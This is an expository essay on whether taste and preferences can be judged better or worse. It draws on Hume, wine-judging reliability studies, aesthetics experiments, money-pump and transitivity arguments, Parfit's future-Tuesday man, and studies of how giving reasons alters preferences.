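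The ability to detect an ingredient is easy to test. Suppose the canteen cook gives Ann three bowls of soup, one of which contains a pinch of coriander, and asks her to pick the odd one out. She would be right a third of the time by guessing. If she picks correctly at least nine times out of ten, it is unlikely to be luck, since a guesser would do that well in only about one of every 2,800 sets of ten tries. If Carl can only guess, Ann is better than he is at detecting coriander. But Carl loves coriander, and he could accept this result and still rank the bowl with coriander first.

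Hume uses the bad critic's own taste to argue that a critic who detects more has better taste. He would show the bad critic a principle that the critic already accepts in strong, simple cases, then show that it applies to the work in dispute. For example, a drinker who hates wine that reeks of leather should accept that a trace of leather is a flaw, even if he failed to notice it. This argument won't work on a drinker who enjoys a note of leather, as some do. It can also fail with drinkers who hate a strong leather taste, because something that is disgusting in large amounts can be an improvement in small ones, as salt is in soup.

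The philosopher Barry Smith defends the objectivity of both abilities, and his case for detection is the better one. In *The Objectivity of Tastes and Tasting*, he distinguishes a wine's tastes, which are properties of the wine, from tasting, which is the drinker's experience. When white Burgundy seems different to someone who has just brushed her teeth, she concludes that this is a bad time to find out what it tastes like, not that the wine has changed. If the taste were only her sensation at that moment, no moment could be better or worse for discovering it.

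People with different bodies may also detect different tastes in the same substance. Smith's example is phenol-thio-urea, a chemical that is bitter to about 75% of people in most populations and tasteless to the rest. He thinks the bitterness is really there, that the other 25% fail to detect it, and that it would remain even if everyone who could taste it died out. He likewise thinks the wine in the cask tasted of both leather and iron, so both kinsmen were right.

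Some philosophers reply that a taste is only a tendency to produce certain experiences in normal tasters, and that what is normal varies with people's bodies and diets. Smith objects that a wine would then have a different taste for every combination of drinker, food and temperature, and there would be no reason to call any one of them *the* taste of the wine. His opponents could answer that people choose standard conditions for practical reasons, much as they judge the colour of a coat in daylight. But on either account, a drinker with toothpaste in his mouth can be wrong about what a wine tastes like, so its taste is not just one drinker's reaction to it.

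Tasters can still be badly wrong about the flavours they detect. Smith mentions an experiment in which the psychologist Frédéric Brochet asked experienced tasters to describe a white wine and a red. The next day he gave them the white wine again, coloured with a tasteless red dye, and they described it in the words they had used for the red. Smith suggests that sight may be part of tasting. Even if it is, the dye had no flavour, so the tasters attributed flavours to the wine because of its colour.

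Smith's case for ranking starts from the fact that people can prefer what they admit is worse. He will always choose a good Chablis over the finest Chenin Blanc, but he accepts that critics are right to call the Chenin exceptional. He thinks quality consists of features such as balance, in which fruit, alcohol, acidity and tannin (which dries the mouth) combine without any one dominating. Winemakers work hard to achieve balance and often fail, so it isn't just in the drinker's mind. However, Smith allows that the same wine could be balanced at several points, and that different tasters may recognise different ones.

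Two famous wine critics, Robert Parker and Jancis Robinson, disagreed sharply about the 2003 vintage of Château Pavie, a Bordeaux. According to Smith, they largely agreed about what the wine was like, but Parker praised the same qualities that Robinson criticised as excessive and disrespectful of the Bordeaux style. This supports Smith's view that experts can detect the same things, but it counts against the idea that detecting them settles how good the wine is.

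### Are good judges just people who like good things?

Critics have accused Hume of arguing in a circle by defining the best works as those that good judges admire, and good judges as the people who admire the best works. If that were his theory, anyone could make their own favourites the standard by choosing judges who share them.

The usual reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Peter Kivy, is that we can use the five marks to identify good judges without knowing which works they like. Hume says that whether a person has these marks is a question of fact. Some are easy to check. An experimenter could measure delicacy with the three bowls, count the years a person has practised, and reduce prejudice by hiding the label on a bottle or the name on a manuscript.

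The reply breaks the circle but raises further questions of the same kind. Somebody has to decide which comparisons a judge should have made and whether an interpretation of a novel shows good sense, and those decisions already involve views about art. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu gave a reason to distrust them. As Bonard and colleagues summarise his argument, what counts as good taste usually coincides with the taste of the dominant class and helps make that class's superiority look natural. Hume's marks do not mention class, but people with money and leisure have more chance to acquire practice and comparison. This unequal access does not make the marks irrelevant.

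Jerrold Levinson called it the real problem with Hume's standard to explain why an ordinary reader who enjoys other books should care what Hume's judges enjoy, even if he accepts that they exist and knows their preferences. Levinson answered in 2002 that works which have pleased people across centuries and cultures have shown an unusual power to reward attention. People who can appreciate those works are good at spotting the same power elsewhere, so their enthusiasm is evidence that the reader is missing something he would value.

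Hume similarly says in passing that a delicate taste for wit and beauty is always desirable, because it is the source of the finest and most innocent enjoyments. He also thinks that many people who would miss a fine passage on their own can enjoy it once somebody points it out. But he admits that a very delicate palate for food can be a great inconvenience to a person and his friends. Delicate taste in art may have the same drawback, since Hume says that a person used to the best work finds far inferior work painful. The educated reader therefore gains some pleasures and loses others.

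Levinson's answer is a good reason for a curious reader to try Milton. It is weaker for someone who would need years of study before enjoying him and is happy already. The reason depends on the reader's wanting richer experiences, or on richer experiences being worth having whether he wants them or not, and Hume's theory of beauty as a feeling cannot easily supply the second. (Choosing a critic whose tastes match one's own avoids the problem, but then the critic is useful as a predictor rather than as a superior judge.)

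### Kant on the agreeable and the beautiful

Immanuel Kant, who read Hume's essay in translation, thought that only some of our judgments of liking imply that other people should agree. In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), he imagined a man who says that Canary wine is agreeable and doesn't mind being corrected to say that it is agreeable *to him*. But Kant thought it would be ridiculous to call a poem beautiful "for me", because a person who calls it beautiful is claiming that everyone ought to find it so.

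Kant's explanation is that enjoying the agreeable involves wanting the thing, while pleasure in beauty does not. A hungry diner likes the smell of curry partly because he wants to eat it. Someone can admire a rose without wanting to own it or do anything with it. Since her pleasure doesn't come from a private desire, Kant argued, she has to suppose it comes from something she shares with everyone else.

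This last step is doubtful, because a pleasure can be private without depending on a desire. For example, a melody may appeal to someone because her grandmother used to hum it, even if she has forgotten that. Kant could say that she has mistaken an agreeable tune for a beautiful one, but then she cannot tell from her own feeling which it is.

The surveys of ordinary people also seem to count against Kant, since most French students gave the same answer about beauty as about food. Kant could reply that he was describing what a judgment of beauty demands, not predicting how people would answer a survey. That reply protects his theory from the survey results but makes it less useful. If two people each demand that everyone agree with them about a painting, Kant's distinction doesn't tell them who is right, while Hume's five marks at least give them something to check.

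### Do expert judges agree with themselves?

If some people are better at ranking, they should at least give the same thing the same rank twice. Robert Hodgson tested this in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (2008), using between 65 and 70 judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four judges received a flight of 30 glasses, three of them poured from the same bottle. About 10% of the judges kept their scores for the identical wine within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave it scores that ranged from bronze to gold.

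A judge who gives the same wine both bronze and gold is reliably reporting neither its objective quality nor a lasting taste of her own. Some of the inconsistency may come from exhaustion. The Los Angeles Times (2009) reported that judges at the California State Fair could face 150 or more wines in a day, and that the organisers planned to cut this to as few as 75 and to drop judges who were inconsistent year after year.

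A second analysis, Hodgson's (2009) *How Expert are "Expert" Wine Judges?*, used weighted kappa, a statistic that is 1 when two sets of scores agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. It penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Hodgson suggested that an expert should reach 0.7, and fewer than 30% of the judges in either of two studies did. A UC Davis summary of research on wine judges reports that two thirds of the judges showed significant reliability when they scored wines twice. This is compatible with Hodgson's finding, because "significant" means that a judge's two sets of scores were related more closely than chance would easily explain, which is a much lower standard than 0.7. A judge who added two points to every wine the second time would also count as reliable on that measure, because her ranking would be unchanged.

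Different competitions agree even less. Goode (2009), in *Are wine competitions reliable?*, discusses an analysis of 13 US competitions and the 2,440 wines that had entered more than three of them. Of these wines, 47% won a gold medal somewhere, and 84% of the gold medallists received no award in another competition. The 84% figure somewhat overstates the disagreement, because a wine that enters many competitions has many chances to fail, but it is still hard to see the medals as a shared judgment.

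Judges seem to rate bad wine more reliably than good wine. Hodgson found that they were more consistent about what they disliked, and Smith also remarks that there is little disagreement about awful wine. Hume's most convincing example likewise compared a great poet with a poor one. The evidence fits a modest version of Hume's view, in which experts can recognise a serious failure but have much less authority to decide which of two good wines deserves the gold medal.

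Price is another possible sign of quality, but it has little relation to how much people enjoy a wine when they don't know what it cost. *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) analysed more than 6,000 blind tastings. There were more than 500 tasters, and the wines cost from $1.65 to $150, according to a note on Jancis Robinson's website, *Do expensive wines taste better?* (2008). On average, people enjoyed the expensive wines slightly less. The researchers' fuller model predicts that people without wine training would rate a wine about four points lower on a 100-point scale than one that cost a tenth as much. Among trained tasters this negative relationship disappeared, and there were some signs of a positive one.

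The study shows that an untrained drinker has no reason to expect more pleasure from a more expensive bottle, which is the sceptical reader's complaint about Milton applied to wine. It does not show that training is useless or that trained tasters are snobs, since they didn't know the prices either. Training may have taught them to enjoy features that make wine expensive, or people who already enjoyed those features may have been keener to train. Price is also a poor measure of quality, because it reflects scarcity and reputation.

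### How much of taste do people share?

Hume believed that the principles of taste are nearly the same in everyone, and that most differences come from defects in the judge. Psychologists have tried to measure how much of people's taste is shared. They can ask each person to rate the same pictures twice, then divide the ratings into three parts: a shared part that also appears in other people's ratings, a private part that recurs when the same person rates the picture again, and noise that does not recur. The second round is needed to distinguish private taste from noise.

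Johannes Hönekopp used this approach in 2006 to study how attractive people find faces, and found that shared and private taste contributed about equally. Earlier researchers had often reported much stronger agreement, partly because they compared the average ratings of groups, in which private differences mostly cancel out. If shared and private taste varied by equal amounts and there were no noise, the ratings of two individuals would have a correlation of 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the average ratings of two groups of 100 people would have a correlation of about 0.99.

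Faces are also an unusually favourable case for finding shared taste. Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts of human culture*, compared five kinds of image, including faces, natural landscapes, architecture and paintings. According to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' press release on the research, *Beautiful Nature* (2018), people agreed most about faces, then about landscapes, and very little about architecture or art. The release exaggerates in adding that one person's favourite artwork was likely to be another's least favourite. Low agreement means only that Ann's favourite painting is a poor guide to what Carl will like.

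Vessel and colleagues also found that people were about as consistent with themselves for paintings as for faces, so the disagreement about art came at least partly from fairly stable tastes that other people did not share. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2018) suggests that tastes in art may differ because features of art and buildings have no clear relevance to most people's lives, whereas people in many cultures like symmetrical faces and open landscapes with water.

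These findings count against the idea that untrained people all respond alike to art. Hume could accept them, since he thought most people lack the marks of a good judge. He would then have to predict that people agree more as they gain practice and lose their prejudices. The wine competitions give that prediction little support, although Hume was not describing tired judges with 150 glasses to taste.

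### Does familiarity explain the classics?

Hume prefers to rely on the long run, in which prejudices fade and Homer keeps his readers. But people may admire Homer because schools keep assigning him. The psychologist James Cutting tested a version of this explanation by showing his students Impressionist paintings during lectures, some more often than others. The students came to prefer the ones they had seen more often. If exposure alone makes people like a painting, the test of time might measure only which paintings museums and textbooks happened to reproduce.

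The paintings Cutting used were all respectable, so he could not tell whether exposure would help a bad one. Aaron Meskin, Mark Phelan and colleagues tested this in *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (2013). They repeatedly showed students paintings by Thomas Kinkade, an American painter of glowing cottages whom many critics despise, and by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais. The students liked the Kinkades less the more often they had seen them, but showed no such decline for the Millais paintings.

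This is some of the best evidence for Hume's view that time exposes faults, because the students changed their minds by looking at the pictures, without a critic's guidance. The result also fits his remark that florid, superficial beauty pleases at first and soon palls. But the experiment compared only two painters, and Kinkade's pictures are so alike that the students may have grown bored with them. The researchers also relied on their own view, and that of most critics, that Kinkade is a bad painter. They could repeat the experiment with many more painters, but someone would still have to decide which were bad.

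## Can a preference be irrational?

A diner can object to somebody's choice of lunch without claiming to have better taste. She may think he has a fact wrong, that his choice conflicts with other things he wants, or that what he wants makes no sense in itself. Almost everyone accepts that a false belief can lead a person to prefer the wrong thing, but far fewer accept that a preference can be irrational when the person has the facts right and it conflicts with none of his other preferences.

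### Preferences that rest on a false belief

Dora, who eats in the canteen, brings a sandwich whenever the cook serves pasta, because she thinks the pasta is unhealthy. A colleague can find out how much of her preference depends on facts by asking "why?" until she has no more facts to give:

1. Why does she prefer the sandwich? The pasta is bad for her.
2. Why is it bad for her? The sauce is full of cream, which contains a lot of saturated fat.
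3. Why does the fat matter? It raises her risk of heart disease.
4. Why does she mind about heart disease? It could make her ill or kill her, and she wants to stay alive and well.
5. Why does she want that? She just does.

Part of her preference consists of factual claims about the cream, the fat and the disease, which other people can check. The rest is her wish to stay alive and well. If the cook tells her that the sauce is made of tomatoes, without cream, she loses her reason to avoid the pasta, though nobody has questioned her wish to be healthy.

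If Dora keeps bringing sandwiches after hearing this, she probably left out a reason, such as a dislike of soft pasta. Her colleague could look for it by asking which lunch she would choose if both were equally healthy. This question is a useful check on the first method, since people sometimes make up the reasons they give.

Theories of rational decision rely on a similar split. According to Lumer (1998), in *Which Preferences Shall Be the Basis of Rational Decision?*, they normally separate a person's basic preferences from the others and use only the basic ones to work out what she should do. With such a theory, we can criticise some of Dora's preferences while still relying on what she really cares about.

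A preference based on a false belief need not be irrational. In *Ethics out of Economics*, the philosopher John Broome (1999) describes brushing his teeth thoroughly twice a day, believing that this was good for them, until his dentist hinted that the brushing was wearing them out. If the dentist was right, Broome had preferred the worse option, but he had good grounds for his belief. He would be irrational only if he accepted the dentist's view, had no other reason for thorough brushing, and still preferred it.

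Brandt (1998), in *The Rational Criticism of Preferences*, thinks facts can also undermine the remainder. On his account, people come to want a type of thing because they have experienced it together with something pleasant, and this process can go wrong. They may generalise from an unusual case, as Dora does if she dislikes pasta because a bad prawn in a pasta dish once made her ill. They may also absorb a teacher's suggestion or overlook something unpleasant about the thing they want. Brandt proposes counting a preference as rationally criticised by facts when vivid reflection on such a defect changes it.

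This test depends heavily on Dora's psychology. If she thinks hard about the prawn and still feels queasy at the sight of pasta, her dislike passes. Vivid reflection can also change a preference without correcting any error. Someone who enjoys sausages may go off them after picturing a sausage factory, even if he already knew how sausages are made.

### Preferences that conflict with each other

A person can have all the facts and still have conflicting preferences. Sometimes a preference about ends conflicts with a preference about means. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome describes two actions whose results are the only difference between them that the person cares about. If she prefers the result of the first action, it is irrational for her to prefer doing the second.

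The best-known test of consistency is transitivity. A person's preferences are transitive if, whenever she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. If Ben prefers soup to curry and curry to pasta, but pasta to soup, his preferences form a circle and are not transitive.

The money pump is an argument that such a circle is irrational. Frank Ramsey had the basic idea in the 1920s, and Donald Davidson and colleagues developed it in 1955. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a stamp collector who pays 10 cents for each swap. Suppose the canteen cook tries out a menu of three dishes and gives each diner a ticket for one. Ben has a soup ticket, and a colleague offers him a series of swaps at 10p each.

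| Swap | Ben gives up | Ben gets | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Soup | Pasta | 10p |
| 2 | Pasta | Curry | 20p |
| 3 | Curry | Soup | 30p |

Ben preferred what he got to what he gave up in every swap, but he now has the ticket he started with and is 30p poorer. After ten rounds he would have lost £3. The colleague can still make money if Ben is indifferent about two of the swaps, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows. Ben should then be willing to make those two for nothing, and he pays only for the third.

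The argument needs several assumptions:

- Ben is willing to swap whenever he prefers the other dish.
- He can compare packages of food and money, such as "curry and 20p poorer" and "pasta and 10p poorer".
- However much he has already paid, there is always some sum, perhaps a tiny one, that he would pay for the next swap.
- His preferences among the dishes stay the same throughout.
- He takes each offer as it comes. If he foresaw the whole series, he might refuse the first swap.

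Philosophers have designed more complicated money pumps to catch people who plan ahead. Ben could also protect himself by refusing to trade, and in real life hardly anyone exploits people like him. Defenders of the argument reply that, even if nobody exploits him, Ben's preferences favor each step in a series that leads to an outcome he thinks is worse than where he began.

Davidson also defended transitivity without relying on trades, by comparing "preferred to" with "longer than". If a table could be longer than a bench, the bench longer than a shelf, and the shelf longer than the table, it would be unclear what anyone meant by length. Another argument is that preferences should guide choices. If Ben can choose from all three dishes, his preferences can't guide him, because whichever dish he is about to take, he prefers another.

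Some cases make the rule look too strict. Imagine 1,000 cups of coffee, the first with no sugar and each of the others with one more grain than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between one cup and the next, so a drinker who takes his coffee black might be indifferent between them. If indifference were transitive, he would also have to be indifferent between the first cup and the last, which has 999 grains, but he clearly prefers the first.

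Warren Quinn's "self-torturer" has a similar problem with more at stake. He wears a device that causes pain, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up one setting, which barely changes the pain, and receive $10,000. He may never turn it down. Every step seems worth taking, but at the top he would have $10 million and be in such pain that he would gladly give back all the money to return to zero.

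In other cases, different features matter in different comparisons. A buyer might compare cars A and B on speed, B and C on safety, and A and C on beauty. Larry Temkin has argued that we have no reason to expect preferences formed this way to be transitive. Broome replies that the value of a fully described car cannot depend on which car it is compared with. If the comparison changes something the buyer cares about, the car's description should include that change. Broome noticed that this natural defence of transitivity creates a problem for people who think rationality requires only consistency.

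### Preferences that are unreasonable in themselves

Hume thought that a passion could be unreasonable only when it came with a false judgment, and that even then the unreasonable part was the judgment. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he wrote that it would not be against reason for him to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger", or to choose his own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness. This position fits his later view that a feeling of beauty refers to nothing beyond itself and so cannot be false. Hume could still call a man who preferred the world's destruction cruel, but he would not say the man had reasoned badly.

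Broome distinguishes two kinds of follower. Extreme Humeans say that no preference is irrational, and stop there. Moderate Humeans agree about single preferences but say that some combinations are irrational, such as Ben's circle. The moderate view is attractive because it lets people criticise Ben without telling him what to want. Broome argues that it is unstable:

1. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to going mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home.
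2. Accused of going round in a circle, he answers that "staying at home" covers two options. Staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering makes him look like a coward, but staying at home when he could have gone to Rome doesn't. His ranking, from best to worst, is home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, home instead of mountaineering. It contains no circle.
3. Anyone can use this defence, because options always differ in what the person turned down to get them. If all such differences may count, transitivity never rules out any pattern of choices.
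4. Transitivity therefore needs a rule about which differences count. One rule would treat two options as the same unless it is rational to prefer one of them. Another would let Maurice list them separately but require him to be indifferent unless the difference justifies a preference.
5. Both rules imply that some preferences are irrational in themselves, which no Humean can accept.

Broome concludes that moderate Humeans must either become extreme or stop being Humeans. His argument also affects the money pump. Ben could say that the soup he ended up with was worth 30p more to him than the soup he began with, because he had turned down curry for it. Most people would see that as an excuse, but a Humean has to explain why it is one without saying that the difference is silly to care about.

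James Dreier suggested in 1996 that what the person cares about can decide the matter. If Maurice minds looking like a coward, "home instead of Rome" and "home instead of mountaineering" are different options for him, and his preferences are consistent. If he hadn't noticed the circle, or had noticed it and didn't care what he was turning down, his preferences are irrational. This is a good answer to Ben, who probably doesn't care which dish he gave up for his soup. But it is hard to test, because nobody can offer Maurice a direct choice between the two "home" options. It also means that a person who sincerely cared about every such difference could choose in any pattern and still be consistent.

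A Humean can also reply that consistency tests assume a complete description of what matters to the person, and that producing this description is a separate task. On this view, transitivity does constrain Maurice's preferences once he has settled on counting either three options or four, provided he doesn't switch between the two to suit himself. This reply preserves the formal theory but leaves open whether anything besides Maurice's word limits how his options can be described.

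In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. When one programme would save 200 people for certain and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone, most people chose the certain one. When one programme meant that 400 people would die for certain and the other had a one-third chance that nobody would die, most chose the gamble. Both choices involve the same numbers of lives and deaths, so the answers look inconsistent. This assumes that "200 saved" and "400 dead" describe the same outcome. Broome could defend that assumption by saying that it is irrational to prefer one to the other. Dreier could defend it by saying that people don't, on reflection, care about the wording, but only Broome's explanation would still apply to somebody who did.

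### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

Derek Parfit looked for a preference that no false belief or inconsistency could explain away. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a man who, in the words quoted by *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, "cares greatly about the quality of his future experiences", except that he doesn't care about pain or pleasure on future Tuesdays. When a Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone. But on any other day, he would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. He knows that the agony will hurt just as much on a Tuesday, and that he will be the one who feels it.

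Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will come on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational, because the fact that a pain will come on a Tuesday is no reason to care less about it. If Parfit is right, Hume was wrong to hold that a preference can be irrational only when it rests on a false belief.

Sharon Street replied in a paper called *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. Chappell (2009) sets out Street's argument and answers it in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. Street thinks the man seems irrational only because Parfit's description leaves so much out. If his indifference ends at midnight on Monday, he arranges the agony on Monday and tries to escape it on Tuesday. That is strange, but it is almost as if a different person took over his body once a week, so it is no longer a simple case of one person with an odd preference.

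In Street's other version, a man called Indy remains indifferent to the pain when Tuesday arrives. Through some quirk of evolution, pain stops troubling him once a week, and he stays calm while feeling it. Since he doesn't suffer from Tuesday's pain in the ordinary way, it seems sensible for him to book his operations for Tuesdays.

Chappell objects that Indy isn't indifferent to Tuesdays as such. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday when pain stopped bothering him. He prefers to have pain when it won't make him suffer, and almost anyone would agree with him. To test for real indifference to Tuesdays, Chappell imagines a machine that can produce exactly the same suffering on any day, if necessary by making Indy believe that Tuesday is Wednesday. Indy must choose now between intense suffering next Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday.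 If he chooses Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, his preference looks as irrational as that of Parfit's man.

This is a strong objection to using Indy to defend Parfit's man. It is weaker against Humeans, because Chappell relies on the intuition that choosing Tuesday would be irrational. A Humean can admit to finding the choice bizarre and horrible but deny that it involves any error.

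Intuitions about time are also less reliable than the example suggests. Nearly everyone would rather have a pain in the past than in the future, and most people find this reasonable. Tom Dougherty, in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, argues that the preference is irrational because of the trade-offs it leads people to make between pain or pleasure and other goods. Other philosophers defend it, and some consider it neither rational nor irrational. If it is irrational, almost everyone has an irrational preference without noticing. If it isn't, Parfit's followers have to explain why it is irrational to care whether a pain falls on a Tuesday or a Wednesday, but not whether it is past or future.

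### Liking chocolate and preferring to eat it

Parfit thought that some of our responses are not open to criticism. In *On What Matters* (2011), he distinguished liking or disliking a sensation from having desires about it. Many people hate the squeak of chalk on a blackboard, and Parfit hated the feel of velvet. He thought that nobody has reasons for such responses, so someone who loves the feel of velvet is no more or less rational than he was.

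But people also have desires about the sensations they like and dislike, and Parfit thought there are reasons for these desires. If touching velvet will give someone a feeling he hates, that is a reason for him to want not to touch it. The reason comes from what the experience will be like for him, and he has it whether or not he now cares about that experience.

Suppose Carl loves the taste of chocolate. He has no reason to love it, and he would not be making a mistake if he came to find it disgusting. His preference about whether to eat a bar of chocolate this afternoon is different, because many facts count for or against eating it. He would enjoy it, which is a reason to eat it. But he may have promised the bar to his daughter, or his doctor may have told him to cut down on sugar. If he prefers to eat the chocolate because he gives no weight to his doctor's advice, a friend can criticise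 that preference without criticising his taste.

Suppose instead that Ann loathes chocolate, knows that it gives her a headache, and has nothing to gain by eating it, not even the satisfaction of proving that she can. She still prefers eating it to eating an apple that she would enjoy. She seems wrong to disregard her dislike of chocolate and her liking for apples in forming this preference, though there is nothing wrong with either taste.

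Parfit's man has the same fault. He dislikes pain on Tuesdays as much as on other days, but until Tuesday comes he has no desire to avoid that day's pain. Indy is harder to classify. If his calm means he no longer dislikes the sensation, his preference for Tuesdays is reasonable by Parfit's standard. If he dislikes it as much as ever but doesn't care that he does, he is much more like the original man.

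People can also have reasons to want different tastes. Ann might want to lose her dislike of coriander because the cook uses it often. That gives her a reason to keep trying small amounts, but it doesn't make coriander taste better, and she isn't irrational if she still dislikes it afterwards.

A Humean can accept most of this but say that Carl has a reason to listen to his doctor only because he wants to stay well. As with the dietitian's advice about fibre, the two explanations have different implications only for someone who doesn't care about his health.

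### The cost of saying that preferences are never irrational

Like extreme Humeans, one therapist claims that preferences are never irrational, in an online essay called *You are not too "irrational" to know your preferences*. In one example, Ash wants ice cream because it will be tasty. Bryce replies that it could make Ash gain weight and die sooner, and that the money would do more good if spent on malaria nets. Ash says, "Sure, but I still want it." Bryce has not corrected any of Ash's beliefs. The therapist thinks that calling such a wish irrational is often just a way of shaming people into giving up what they want.

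The therapist still allows criticism of beliefs, plans and ultimatums. It is not irrational for someone to want a partner who sometimes does the dishes. But she may be mistaken if she concludes that a partner who won't do them cannot love her, and issuing an ultimatum may damage a relationship she wants to keep.

This is sensible advice about likings, but it is harder to defend as a claim about every preference. The therapist describes wants as complex forms of predicted pain and pleasure, but a prediction can be wrong. If Ash wants the ice cream because he expects it to taste as it did when he was six, he may be mistaken, so his want has a factual part. The essay also argues that "inconsistent preferences" is a misleading phrase, because a person is not a single unit whose parts must always agree. That fairly describes someone who wants ice cream and also wants to lose weight, but it doesn't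 help Ben decide whether to pay another 10p.

Anyone who holds the view without exceptions must accept that Parfit's man makes no mistake when he schedules his agony for a Tuesday, and neither does the man who would sacrifice the world to save his finger from a scratch. Other people could condemn the second man and lock him up, but they could not say that he had overlooked a reason to spare the world. An extreme Humean must even say that Ben's circular preferences are not irrational. She can warn him that they will cost him money, and he may change his mind if he dislikes losing money, but she cannot tell him that keeping them would be irrational.

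The view also limits what preferences can justify. Many theories say an action is rational or right because it satisfies someone's preferences. Fehige (2006), in the *Encyclopedia of Social Theory*, reports the objection that preferences should not count if they are sadistic or come from brainwashing or false information. If a preference has to pass a test before it counts, preferences alone do not explain what makes an action rational or right. Someone who thinks preferences are beyond criticism can avoid this problem by counting all of them, including sadistic ones.

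People who think that some preferences are irrational in themselves need a standard for what is worth caring about that doesn't come from the person's own attitudes, and they have to say which preferences it rules out. A diner might know that his fried breakfasts will probably shorten his life by three years and still prefer to keep eating them. He has his facts right, and his preferences are consistent. If he says that he expects those years to be lonely and painful, he is weighing one part of his life against another, and reasonable people could do the same. If he says only that the years are a long way off, he begins to resemble the man who ignores future Tuesdays. But caring less about the distant future is so common that many people would hesitate to call him irrational.

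## What happens to tastes when people give reasons for them?

When a colleague asks Dora why she avoids pasta, the question may change what she prefers, and she may answer with reasons that had nothing to do with her choice. The colleague therefore can't assume that her answers describe a preference she already had. Experiments have produced both effects, although psychologists disagree about what some of the best-known results mean. Whether giving reasons changes a taste is a separate question from whether reasons could justify one, since bad reasons can influence people and good reasons can fail to.

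### Thinking about jams and posters

In the first experiment in Wilson and Schooler's (1991) *Thinking too much*, 49 college students rated five strawberry jams that experts had already rated from good to poor. Before rating them, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the other half wrote about why they had chosen their university major. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the ratings of students who wrote about their majors correlated at 0.55 with the experts' ratings. For students who gave reasons for their likings, the correlation was only 0.11, or almost none.

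The usual explanation is that people mention whatever is easiest to put into words. A student may like a jam for a blend of smell, sweetness and texture that she can't describe. If asked why she likes it, she may mention the lumps of fruit, then give them more weight than she did when she was just eating. The students' ratings did match their stated reasons closely, although some may only have wanted to look consistent.

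The experiment has two weaknesses. Most of the students tasted all five jams before giving any reasons, so they may have mixed up or forgotten some of the flavours. (Five students in an early version wrote their reasons straight after each jam and agreed more with the experts, but five is too few to show much.) It is also unclear why students should want to agree with experts about jam. Wilson and Schooler's second experiment, in which 243 students chose college courses, has a similar problem. Giving reasons again moved students away from expert opinion, but the "experts" were students who had evaluated the courses.

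*Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) avoided this problem by asking people how happy they were with their own choices. The researchers showed five posters to 43 women at the University of Virginia. Two were paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, including a photograph of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Some women wrote about why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their studies and career plans. Each woman then chose a poster to take home while the experimenter was out of the room.

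Of the 21 women who had not given reasons, 20 took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. An average of 25 days later, a researcher phoned to ask whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it and what they would sell it for. The women who had given reasons were less satisfied overall, although they had liked their posters as much as the other women did on the day they chose them.

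The women had written about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, but their reasons for and against the paintings were more evenly balanced. It is easier to explain why a poster of a cat on a rope is funny than why a Monet is good. Wilson and colleagues think the women temporarily adopted the attitude their reasons implied, then returned to their usual way of looking at pictures once the poster was on the wall.

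The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the overall drop in satisfaction. Only eight women who gave reasons chose a humorous poster, and the researchers reached six of them by phone. The explanation also implies that women who gave reasons but still took a painting should have been as satisfied as women who took one without giving reasons. On average they were less satisfied, but the groups are too small for this to be strong evidence against the explanation.

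The effect may also depend on what people are choosing and how much they know about it. It seemed to be stronger among women who had taken fewer art courses, perhaps because people who know more about art give reasons that better match what they like. Wilson and colleagues would not expect the same problem with a can opener, because the obvious reasons for liking one are probably the real ones. *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses* makes the related point that a poster is only meant to please its owner, so her immediate feeling about it is a good guide, and deliberation can get in the way.

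Neither the jam experiment nor the poster experiment seems to have had a published direct replication, and both used small samples. Related evidence includes Nordgren and Dijksterhuis's *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, which reports that too much thinking makes preferences less consistent. But Dijksterhuis's bolder claim, that people choose better when distracted than when thinking, has fared badly. In his early study of a choice between four imaginary cars, 60% of distracted participants picked the best car, compared with 25% of those who had thought about it. The MIT Press Reader describes a later experiment with almost 400 people in which about 60% picked the best option whether or not they had thought about it. The jam and poster results are therefore a reason to be wary of explaining one's tastes on demand, but they don't show that people should leave decisions to their unconscious.

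### Explaining a choice that nobody made

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, tested 180 shoppers at a tasting stall in a Swedish supermarket. Each shopper tasted two jams, said which was better, then tasted the chosen one again and explained the choice. Shoppers did the same with the smell of two teas. For either the jam or the tea, the experimenters used jars with a lid at each end and a different product in each half. They turned the jars over so that the shopper's second sample was of the product he or she had just rejected.

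Shoppers immediately objected to about 14% of the switches. The researchers also counted shoppers who said later that they had noticed, and those who remarked only that the taste or smell had somehow changed, which brought the total to 33% for jam and 32% for tea. Even when the switch was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, shoppers detected no more than half. When they missed a switch, they gave reasons for preferring the product they had actually liked less.

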